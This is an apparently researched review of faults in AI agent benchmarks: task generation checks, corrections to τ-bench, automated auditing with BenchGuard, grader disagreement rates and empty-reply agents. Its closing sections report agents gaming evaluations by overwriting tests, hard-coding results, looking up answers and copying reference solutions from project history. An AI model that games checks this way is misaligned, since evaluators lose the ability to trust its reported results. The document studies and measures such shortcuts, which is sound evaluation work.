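The agent still has to learn who Dana is and which trip she wants to cancel. If her instruction leaves out her customer number, the agent cannot look anything up, and the task fails the check. If the reference wrongly cancels B2, an agent that listens to Dana will cancel A1, and the mismatch will reveal the error. Had the hint included `id="B2"`, the agent might have copied it, and the faulty task would have passed. This could still happen with longer calls, because only two arguments of a four-argument call are hidden and the mistake could be in a visible one.

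*ProgAgent* (2026), a pipeline for training data, uses a more independent agent. The agent writes and runs its own solution to each task, then checks whether the tools, the data and the grader agree with the instruction. If it finds a problem, the pipeline repairs the task and the agent checks it again.

### How reliable is the hinted agent?

Keren and colleagues tested their checking agent on human-written tasks from τ²-bench, which other researchers had since corrected. They counted a task as valid if the corrections left it unchanged, and as invalid if the corrections changed a reference call or substantially rewrote the instruction. They excluded tasks with only minor corrections.

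| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tasks | 42 | 77 |
| Invalid tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Precision: share of accepted tasks that were valid | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Recall: share of valid tasks accepted | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The paper concludes that any task that passes is almost certainly valid. But most of the tasks in the sample were valid to begin with, so a check that accepted every task would have had a precision of 0.84 for the airline tasks and 0.90 for the retail ones. How well the checking agent works on other tasks depends on how often it accepts an invalid one. The paper does not report that rate, but readers can calculate it from the published figures, though the samples are very small.

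The agent accepted none of the eight invalid airline tasks, but with so few tasks, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 31% at the 95% confidence level. An agent that accepted 31% of invalid tasks would reject all eight about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). For retail, a recall of 0.83 means that the agent accepted about 64 of the 77 valid tasks, and a precision of 0.97 implies that it accepted about 66 tasks in total. It therefore accepted about two of the nine invalid tasks, a false acceptance rate of 22% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 60%).

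Suppose a share v of the candidate tasks is valid, and the agent accepts a share r of the valid tasks and a share f of the invalid ones. Its precision is

rv / (rv + f(1 − v)).

With the retail rates, r is 0.83 and f is 0.22. The precision then depends on the quality of the candidates:

| Share of candidates that are valid | Precision |
|---|---|
| 90%, as in the retail sample | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.79 |
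| 25% | 0.55 |

If half the candidates were invalid, about one accepted task in five would be invalid too. The true share of valid candidates in TASTE is unknown, but it may be well above half because five other checks come before the agent. Generated tasks may also have cruder faults than those left in τ²-bench, which would make the faults easier to catch.

However, TASTE uses the same model, Gemini-3-Flash, to write and check tasks, so it may repeat a mistake when checking and pass a faulty task. The validation could not detect this because it used only tasks written by people. A better test would have experts label a few hundred generated candidates, including rejected ones, and compare their labels with the agent's results.

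### How filtering can remove the hardest tasks

The recall figures mean that the agent rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks and about a sixth of the valid retail tasks. If the rejected tasks were mostly the harder ones, the filter makes the benchmark easier. Other filters are stricter. For example, Firefly's removes about half its candidates.

Suppose a pipeline has 100 valid tasks and keeps only those that a checking model solves in one attempt. The model always solves 60 of them and has a 25% chance of solving each of the other 40, so the pipeline keeps all 60 easy tasks but only about ten hard ones. Now suppose that two new agents can both do the easy tasks, and that one solves half the hard tasks and the other a quarter. They would score 80% and 70% on the full set, but about 93% and 89% on the filtered set. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to about four, and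 the test is already close to saturation.

Repeated attempts reduce this effect. With four attempts per task, the pipeline in this example would keep about 27 of the 40 hard tasks. The Beam developers discarded a task only if a strong model failed every one of a set number of attempts. *REDSearcher* (2026), which generates search questions, keeps a question if a strong agent finds the stored answer in at least one of several runs, and drops it if the agent finds another answer that also fits. The remaining questions were still hard. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered about 40% of them, and people with 30 minutes per question answered 47%. However, more attempts also make an agent more likely to match a wrong or ambiguous reference by luck.

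Some pipelines for training data remove easy tasks as well. *ProgAgent* keeps a task only if the share of successful runs is above zero and below 80% for every size of the task's data, which removed 35 of its 250 candidates. *SKT* (2026), which trains agents to use written guides called skills, runs each task with and without the guides to check that they make a difference. A benchmark built with an upper limit like ProgAgent's would be harder for the model used to filter tasks than for an equally capable model with different strengths, so it should not be used to rank the filtering model.

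Giving the checking agent hints is another way to keep difficult tasks, and TASTE's results suggest that it works. Its checking agent, Gemini-3-Flash, often failed the final tasks without hints, so a filter that required it to succeed unaided would have rejected many of them.

TASTE also hardens a task only after the checking agent has passed the cooperative version. This reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it, because the hinted agent has to pass the harder version too. If the agent keeps failing, TASTE may replace a valid but very hard task with a milder one. Skipping the second check would still be risky. For example, if the airline's rules allowed Dana to cancel the decoy booking, the hardened task would have two correct outcomes and the reference would contain only one.

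For some tasks, a program can prove that a solution exists, so the task can stay in the benchmark even if no current agent can do it. *Anchor* (2026) generates tasks with constraints on things such as sourcing, manufacturing and capacity. Before the pipeline writes a task, a constraint solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, has to find a valid final state. In about 11 minutes, Anchor accepted 300 tasks and rejected 732 sets of parameters, 457 of them because of the solver. The method only works when developers can write all the conditions as formulas, and the solver cannot check whether the plain-language request describes the same conditions.

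## What do human reviewers and auditing models find afterwards?

A task can pass every check before release and still be wrong. The fault often goes unnoticed until other people use the benchmark and ask why good agents keep failing the same task. For example, people wrote and checked the tasks in τ-bench, but a later review found that about half of the instructions lacked a necessary detail.

### Correcting τ-bench

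Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, went through all the airline and retail tasks by hand. They work at Amazon and needed a reliable test for a safeguard that makes agents confirm write calls with the user. They found:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 115 |
| Instructions without enough detail | 31 | 53 |
| Listed corrections to reference calls | 24 | 18 |

The missing details are like the one missing from Dana's task when she has two trips to Denver. In one example, a customer with two credit cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card", but the benchmark accepts only one of them.

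Other tasks had wrong reference calls. In one, the reference call sends a passenger a $150 certificate because of a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, which this passenger doesn't want to do, so an agent that follows the policy fails. In a retail task, the reference call exchanges an item for the same item, although the shop's rules require a different version.

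The airline references needed correcting three times as often as the retail ones. This may be partly because Yao and colleagues used repeated trial runs to find gaps in the retail tasks.

Ten of the 42 corrections only change read calls or allow write calls in a different order, so final-state grading should give the same verdict with or without them. Other corrections change which final states are accepted. One, for example, allows a new booking to have either no checked bags or three free ones, while the original reference allowed only no checked bags.

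Some of the corrections are debatable. In one airline task, the customer claims that somebody has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original reference only looks up the booking, while the corrected one cancels it. An agent that refused to act on the unverified claim would now fail, though an airline might well prefer that agent. In another task, Cuadron and colleagues removed a cancellation from the reference because the agent should first ask which of two flights to cancel. But if the agent asks and then cancels the flight the customer chooses, the final records will differ from those produced by the corrected reference, unless the customer's revised instruction rules this out.

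Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults had capped scores at about 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail ones. They ran three models, all now out of date, on both versions without their safeguard:

| Average of three runs | Airline: original | Corrected | Retail: original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
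| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

In the airline domain, GPT-5 went from last place to first, gaining 34 points. The leader also changed in the retail domain, but the final gap of 0.9 points is too small to mean anything. The rise comes partly from fairer grading, since the new version has better references, and partly from more detailed instructions, which make the tasks easier. For example, an agent has less to do when the customer says which card to use without being asked.

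A benchmark's users can also drop faulty tasks instead of repairing them. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, an agent leaderboard page, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. An alternative version, on Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only the other 26. This avoids arguments about the right correction, but it widens the margin of error from 14 to 19 percentage points for an agent that passes half the tasks. Cuadron and colleagues found the instruction alone inadequate in 31 tasks, more than the 24 Princeton counts as faulty, so reviewers evidently differ on how much detail a task needs.

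The faults stayed in the official airline and retail tasks through the release of τ²-bench in 2025. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, corrected them in 2026 with the release of τ³-bench. In its announcement, Sierra credits Amazon's review and fixes submitted by users, several from Anthropic. Yao and colleagues' software repository lists more than 75 fixes, which include removing wrong reference calls, clarifying instructions and changing impossible constraints.

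### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a software repair benchmark that uses a set of tests to decide whether an agent's repair works. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version from which human annotators had removed tasks they considered unreliable. It became one of the most frequently reported coding benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it no longer used SWE-bench Verified to evaluate its own models.

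*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that explanation as evidence that a single round of review is not enough. Some tests still rejected working repairs, and models had encountered benchmark material in their training data, a problem known as contamination. Better screening in 2024 could have reduced the first problem but not contamination, since material can enter training data at any time after release.

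*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading, one from the software project pylint and one from SymPy. The paper's auditing model had flagged both without access to OpenAI's post. The paper also cites an earlier study that found insufficient tests for 5.2% of the Verified tasks. Weak tests can pass a wrong repair, so even after screening, grading could still produce false acceptances as well as false rejections.

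Annotators could miss such faults because, to judge whether a test is too strict, they have to imagine correct repairs that it would reject. Once many agents have attempted the task, their solutions provide real examples.

### Faults that appear after release

A task can also become invalid without anybody changing it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line work, that led to repairs in 28 tasks, about a third of the total. Earlier reviews and user reports had already identified half of them, and the audit found the other 14. A task could have more than one kind of fault:

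| Fault | Share of the 28 tasks |
|---|---|
| Instruction and grader disagree | 57% |
| Outside software or web content has changed | 43% |
| Problems with computing resources or time limits | 29% |

In one task with the first kind of fault, the grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction didn't include this requirement. The resource problems arose because contributors had set the limits based on their own usage, so an agent with a different but reasonable approach could run out of memory or time.

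Reviewers could not have seen the second kind of fault at release. To fix it, the maintainers removed dependencies on outside material where they could and pinned the rest to specific versions. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that no agent had solved several of the tasks before the repairs, but that every task was solved by at least one agent afterwards. The earlier zero scores were therefore at least partly due to faults in the benchmark.

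### Looking for contradictions with a model

Many of these faults are disagreements between two parts of a task that look fine separately. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to find them. It gives a language model four things: the instruction, the reference solution, the grader and the configuration of the environment. They divide the possible defects into 14 kinds under four headings, which Dana's task can illustrate:

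| Location | Kinds of defect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Missing detail; contradiction; impossible request | Dana asks to cancel "my trip" without saying which |
| Reference | Wrong method; wrong data; wrong format | The stored total is 535 instead of 325 |
| Grader | Rejects equivalent solutions; checks something other than the request; misses valid formats; wrong tolerance; ignores randomness | A search for "325" rejects "three hundred and twenty-five dollars" |
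| Environment | Missing software; wrong file paths; too few resources | The airline's server is unreachable during the test |

The model first works out what the instruction requires. It then traces the reference solution and the grader line by line, looks for missing information, and checks the environment. Finally, it merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Each finding includes quoted evidence, a severity, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Findings with a confidence below 0.3 are left out. Ordinary code runs some further checks alongside the model.

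One useful part of the prompt requires the model to consider, for each missing detail, whether an agent could discover it while working. An agent can look up Dana's booking numbers, so the instruction can omit them, but the instruction has to say which trip she wants to cancel because the agent can't look that up.

Tu and colleagues designed BenchGuard for tasks with a definite output, such as a data file, and excluded open-ended conversations and agents that take irreversible actions in the real world. Its results come from scientific analysis tasks, so it may do better or worse on customer-service tasks.

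### What BenchGuard found

ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks, which its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed over several rounds. The BenchGuard audit found 12 more defects, and the creators confirmed all of them.

One of the 12 tasks requires an ordered list of drugs, with one SMILES string per line. SMILES is a text notation for the structure of molecules, in which ethanol is CCO. But the grading script checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that follows the instruction fails because a drug's SMILES string doesn't contain its name, and an agent that ignores the instruction and writes the names has a better chance of passing. A reviewer would have to read both the instruction and the script to notice the problem.

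The 12 defects are a minimum, since nobody knows how many others remain. They also cannot be used to estimate what share of all defects BenchGuard finds, because the audit itself produced the list.

A set of 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, gives a fairer test. Independent experts had revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate issues. They then had five models audit the original tasks:

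| Who found the issue | Issues found, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five models | 20 (83.3%) |
| At least two | 15 (62.5%) |
| At least three | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 (54.2%) |

The 83.3% figure depends on pooling everything that any model reported. A majority vote would have missed more than half the issues.

The five audits together cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes, not counting the time people need to read the results. The models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each, which is enough time to set aside minor remarks but not to settle a question about statistics in biology. Among these, they found 24 that looked like strong possible defects, which formed five clusters after they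 removed duplicates.

One unmatched finding concerned a question about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", meaning genes whose activity differs reliably between groups. The reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the instruction doesn't mention this. All five models noticed the omission, which the experts had not corrected. The experts did clarify an ambiguous "frequency ratio" that all five models missed. They also added a requirement to give one answer as a decimal, although the grader already accepted percentages too.

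### Auditing 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea on a much larger scale. In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads a benchmark and locates the files for each task. A second agent inspects them with command-line tools and looks for problems in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation. It rates a problem as major if it makes the task unsolvable and as minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it.

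They ran this on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. These are the shares of tasks that the agent flagged, for all nine domains and for five of them:

| Domain | Tasks | Major problem | Only minor problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
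| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 produced these percentages by reading the task files, without seeing any agent attempt the tasks. Nobody has checked most of the 8,819 tasks with a major flag, but Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks. They judged 73% to be correct and 91% to be at least partly correct. With so few findings, the first figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. It is also weak evidence about the 39 safety and medical benchmarks, since most of them must have been outside the sample.

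Terminal-Bench 2 provides a more independent comparison because its maintainers had proposed fixes without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues set aside some routine changes and divided the rest into 21 issues. The audit found 14 of them, a recall of 67%, or 17 counting partial matches. It reported 24 findings, so its precision was 58%, or 71% counting partial matches.

That precision is a lower bound because the maintainers' list is incomplete. A real defect that the audit reports but the maintainers haven't fixed counts as a false alarm. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings in tasks that the maintainers had left unchanged and judged 8 of them correct.

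The recall and precision on Terminal-Bench don't carry over directly to the 25.7%, because the auditor there was an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and could also read recorded runs and test results. When Wang and colleagues audited a group of benchmarks both with and without recorded runs, the audit without runs gave a major flag to only 53%, on average, of the tasks that got one in the audit with runs. The true share of defective tasks could therefore be lower than 25.7% because of false alarms, or higher because of missed defects.

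When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This increase is weak evidence that the flags are right. Scores would rise if defects in those tasks had caused correct solutions to be rejected, but they would also rise if the auditor tended to flag tasks that are merely hard.

### Why authors miss their own assumptions

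Tu and colleagues attribute many of the gaps in instructions to solution fixation and the curse of knowledge. Solution fixation is the tendency to stay attached to a solution one already has, and the curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining what somebody else doesn't know. An author who has just solved a task reads the instruction with the solution in mind and fills in missing details without noticing. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions.

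In one BIXBench question, for example, the agent must compare gene activity between a disease group and a control group. The reference solution also adjusts for the patients' sex. The author may have considered this ordinary good practice, but an agent that makes the comparison without this adjustment can get a different answer and fail.

Neither team tested the explanation, for example by having authors and outside experts review the same tasks. It fits the evidence from BIXBench, where 21 of the 24 issues were missing or ambiguous details in the question. Some of that imbalance arises because Tu and colleagues assign doubtful defects to the instruction rather than the reference.

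Generated tasks can have a similar problem when the model that writes or checks a request can see the reference calls. BenchGuard's auditors also see the solution, but their prompt tells them to look for choices in it that the instruction doesn't justify. A pipeline could have its checking models look for such choices before release.

### Dividing the work between models and people

Models are well suited to finding errors in tasks because they can compare every line of a solution with every sentence of an instruction. An audit that costs about 30 cents a task can also be repeated whenever something changes. Using models from several companies helps because they find different problems. On BIXBench, for example, only GPT-5.4 reported cases where the grader unfairly favoured one method.

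Showing auditing models the agents' attempts helps if the attempts are detailed enough. With the agents' full programs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 11 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, up from 10 without them. On BIXBench, where the auditing models received only short summaries of the attempts, two of the five found fewer issues than they had without the summaries.

People still have to decide which reported problems are real and how to fix them. Some decisions require knowledge of the field, as with the "frequency ratio", and others are about what the test should reward, as with the customer who claims to have approval by phone. The task's author can explain why the solution drops two samples, but someone else should judge whether the instruction makes that clear.

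Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the tasks that no model flagged, to estimate how many defects remain. If audits find about two-thirds of the known defects, as on Terminal-Bench, a clean result is only moderate evidence that a task is valid. Experts who review individual runs can also find faults that are hard to see in the task files.

Each round of repairs also makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Terminal-Bench fixed another 19 tasks for version 4.0 and now numbers its releases as software developers do. An increase in the first number means that the tasks or the agents' environment has changed enough that users need to rerun their agents.

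## How often does a benchmark's verdict disagree with an expert?

To find the share of wrong grades, experts have to read individual runs, decide whether each one succeeded, and compare their answers with the official verdicts. Counting faulty tasks is not enough, because an agent can fail a faulty task through its own mistake, and a grader can misjudge a run on a sound task.

### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

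In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published such a comparison for 496 runs. Three experts read the request, the tool calls, the replies and the changes to the environment, and settled their differences afterwards. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. The experts' verdict differed from the official one in 92 runs, or 18.5%. The paper gives no margins of error for the four benchmarks, but the counts imply these confidence intervals:

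| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Runs | Disagreements | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Final database and required statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 6–17% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge checks the answer for expected claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | 8–22% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15–26% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge with key points | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | 22–40% |

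LiveMCPBench's grader clearly did worse than τ²-bench Retail's. The order of the other two is less certain because their intervals overlap. BFCL's rate also shows that grading by program does not guarantee accuracy.

The rates for each benchmark come from only one agent, Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. A grader that rejects unusual routes makes more mistakes with an agent that often takes them, so a different agent could produce quite different rates. The paper also doesn't report how often the three experts disagreed with each other, which would help show how reliable their verdicts are.

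The error in a benchmark's score can be smaller than its disagreement rate, because false rejections and false acceptances offset each other. In τ²-bench Retail, eight of the 11 disagreements were false rejections and three were false acceptances, so the official score was too low by five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the other benchmarks.

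A closer review of BFCL covered 50 multi-turn tasks, 25 of which the agent had officially failed. The grader rejected 20 of those 25 because the simulated state didn't match the reference. Some were real failures, where the agent had left out a required action. In others, the state differed only by a punctuation mark or in a field unrelated to the request. BFCL checks every turn, so an agent that makes a mistake fails even if it corrects the mistake in a later turn.

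### A wrong total and a missing return

One false rejection closely resembles the mistake of storing 535 as the total for Dana's trips. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported a total of $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the expected state. But the grader failed the run because the agent's messages did not contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling.

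A more flexible search would not have helped, because the stored figure was wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under Retail although it concerns flights, so it may not be one of the 11 retail disagreements.

In one run that the experts judged a false acceptance, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool, and the run passed because the database had not changed and nothing in the grading required a return. The unchanged database could match the stored outcome only if that outcome also contained no returns. If the customer was entitled to the returns, the reference was wrong as well. If the shop's rules prohibited them, the transfer may have been reasonable, and the experts' verdict would be open to dispute.

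### One agent, 23 scores

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times without changing the agent or the settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

Some of this variation comes from the agent, which takes different steps each time, and some comes from the grading. Mo and colleagues wrote key points for each task by hand, but the default scorer, from a software package called OpenBench, normally has a language model write new ones from the task text on every run. It uses the human key points only if that step fails. A model judge, by default the small GPT-4.1-mini, then decides whether the run satisfies the new list. The same behaviour could therefore pass or fail depending on how strict the list is.

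The 23 scores do not show how much of the variation comes from the agent and how much from the grading. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two would require a different experiment, in which the judge repeatedly grades the same recorded runs, both with fixed key points and with new ones.

The variation is surprisingly large. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. It should be lower in practice, because an agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. The observed 5.4 points suggest that many verdicts were close to a toss-up, or that something affected whole runs at once, such as a server outage. With only 23 runs, the estimate is too rough to be sure.

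The 18.9-point range depends partly on the number of runs, since more runs produce more extreme scores. The standard deviation is more useful for comparing agents. With this much variation, a gap of up to 15 points between two equally good agents would be unsurprising if each ran once. Averaging four runs per agent would reduce that to about 7.5 points.

### How well Tool-Veritas did

Vaghasiya and colleagues have a stake in these results, because they propose their own replacement benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, a program checks facts such as whether a file exists or a record has changed. A model judge assesses only what a program can't easily check, such as whether the agent explained the outcome properly, and it cannot overrule a failed check. If a tool call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it within the turn, and the benchmark counts successes that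 needed a correction separately.

Six models attempted 70 tasks each. The benchmark's verdict matched the experts' in 401 of the 420 runs, or 95.5%. In the other 19, the benchmark rejected a run that the experts accepted.

Vaghasiya and colleagues say that this is not a controlled comparison with the other four benchmarks, because the tasks and most of the models were different. The tasks were also fairly easy for these models. The experts judged 365 of the 420 runs successful, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time, as often as MCP-Atlas's grader did on its own tasks. Corrected for chance, the agreement on Tool-Veritas gives a kappa of about 0.83, which is good, but the published figures don't allow the same calculation for every other benchmark.

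The absence of false acceptances is also limited evidence. Only 55 runs failed according to the experts, so the true false acceptance rate could still be around 5%. A fair test would apply both kinds of grading to the same runs and have experts judge them without knowing either verdict.

The results show how much a disagreement rate can depend on the agent. With the same tasks and grader, there were no disagreements for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six in 70 runs for GPT-4o-mini. Each rate in the main audit is based on one agent, so it could miss such differences.

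### Wrong failures in computer use

Similar mistakes occur when agents work through a screen instead of calling named functions. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. In the other seven (4.7%), the task itself was broken.

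| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but they show different kinds of fault. WebArena's grader rejected an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. OSWorld's graders missed valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks required battery data that the virtual machine didn't have. On AssistantBench, the problems came from the websites. One agent looking for a restaurant got an error from a search engine, then ran into a test meant to keep bots out. Unlike the WebArena rejection, this failure would have happened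 even with a better grader.

Dong, Ma and colleagues had two language models label all 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure. The other 46 kept the label the models agreed on. One group considered 20.2% of the 104 verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. The groups gave the same label 85.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. These runs were mostly the harder cases, but the difference between the two rates shows that the rate of wrong verdicts depends on who judges them, which the confidence interval doesn't reflect.

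The number of grader errors found also depends on what the auditors can see. Without the screenshots, one model found eight errors instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten. If a benchmark publishes only scores, or only the agents' text, auditors cannot find many of its mistakes.

### What an audit of failures leaves out

The 15.3% is a share of the failures, whereas the false rejection rate is a share of the successful runs. To calculate that rate, an auditor also needs to know how many of the passes were correct.

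The 100 runs used earlier to illustrate a grader's mistakes show the difference. The grader passed 50 runs, two of them wrongly, and failed 50, of which 12 had succeeded. An audit of only the failures would find that 24% were wrong (12 of 50), although the false rejection rate is 20% (12 of the 60 successful runs). Correcting those errors would raise the agent's score from 50% to 62%. An audit of only the passes would find the two false acceptances and lower the score to 48%. Only an audit of both groups would give the true success rate of 60%.

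If P is the share of runs that passed, a the share of passes that were wrong, and b the share of failures that were wrong, the corrected success rate is

P(1 − a) + (1 − P)b.

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.60. Auditors can estimate a and b from a random sample of each group. Auditing only failures amounts to assuming that a is zero, so it can never lower a score. The formula doesn't apply to broken tasks, because nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded on a working version. Those tasks should be repaired or removed.

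WebArena marks some successful runs as failures and some unsuccessful ones as successes. Dong, Ma and colleagues found successful runs among those marked as failures. Zhu and colleagues had already found in 2025 that its grader ignored irrelevant extra material in an answer and that its model judge accepted empty replies on some tasks. They estimated that these faults, which an audit of failures could not have found, made scores too high by 1.4% to 5.2%.

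### The agent that does nothing

A simple way to look for false acceptances is to test an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent on τ-bench that returned only empty replies. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks reported for an agent based on GPT-4o.

The tasks it passed contain requests that the agent should refuse, like a cancellation that Dana's fare doesn't allow, and don't require the agent to report any particular information. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could pass another 2% of the airline tasks by printing the entire database, because the grader only searched for certain text in the agent's messages. Together, the two tricks give a score of 40%.

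Ordinary scores are hard to interpret because empty replies pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks. The best score on Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard is 56%, or 28 tasks. An agent with that score could have passed anywhere from nine to 28 of the 31 tasks that an empty reply fails. Half of the leaderboard's 26 entries, all with models from 2025, score below 38%. Each of those agents must have failed at least one task that an empty reply would pass, probably by changing a record it should have left alone. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show whether an agent is bad at acting or at refusing.

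The flaw appears not to have been fixed. Sierra, Yao and colleagues' company, corrected many tasks in its March 2026 release. However, *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which compares the scoring before and after the release, reports that the airline tasks kept the same checks on the final database and on required statements. An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass any airline task that requires no database changes or statements. The share of such tasks may no longer be 38%, because the release also changed some reference calls. Nobody seems to have published a new score for the do-nothing agent.

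The new retail version can also have a model judge check statements about the conversation, which could catch an agent that never speaks, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have any such statements. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes five of the 115 tasks in the original retail test. Princeton HAL's reasons for reducing its airline set to 26 tasks include wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions, but not the possibility of passing by doing nothing.

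Running an empty agent before release takes almost no effort, so benchmark developers have little excuse to skip it. They should report its score next to those of the real agents.

### Passes earned by shortcuts

Running a deliberately useless agent can show whether a grader passes agents that haven't solved the task. For example, Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on the programming benchmark SWE-Lancer by overwriting the tests with ones that always pass. To learn whether real agents exploit such flaws, someone has to read the logs of their passing runs.

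For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected logs from 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. They analysed 1,634 runs from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search logs for specified behaviour. They then checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench, some agents guessed answers from common patterns instead of doing the required search. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online, in the published dataset or in a research paper. On CORE-Bench and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

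Kapoor and colleagues also learned from the logs that some of the worked examples in the prompt of an agent that came with τ-bench were tasks from the test. This leak would have made the agent's scores meaningless even if the task files and the grader had been perfect. They discovered it only after paying for the runs, and then removed the agent's results.

These findings prove that shortcuts occur, but they don't give the share of passes that relied on them. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI come closer to measuring that share in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, which examines 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks, including MCP-Atlas. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't truly solve the intended task. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the log also shows a workaround for the test, evidence that the agent chose the workaround knowingly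 or that the workaround was inherently deceptive, and a connection between the workaround and the grade.

The most common violation was finding the reference solution in a software project's stored history. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation changed sharply between models:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Most recent model tested |
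|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Code that an agent copied from the answer may work perfectly, so an expert who looked only at the result would agree with the grader. Whether the pass is wrong depends on the purpose of the test. The pass correctly shows that the software now works, but it is no evidence that the agent could have repaired it without the answer.

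The percentages are not a general measure of a model's honesty. Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same software or network access, and they counted a task if any of several passing attempts contained a violation. A model that stops copying may also fail the task, and the study includes only tasks the model passed. To check this for Anthropic's models, they compared Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on only the 36 tasks that both had passed. The rates were still 67% and 11%, so most of the drop is not due to differences in which tasks the models passed.

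Language models assigned the labels, and the human check covered only 39 runs. Two of the researchers labelled these runs and agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them, but the kappa was only 0.25, most likely because nearly all the runs fell into one category. The models' labels matched in all 31 cases where the two researchers agreed on the exact label, which is reassuring about clear cases but provides little evidence about disputed ones.

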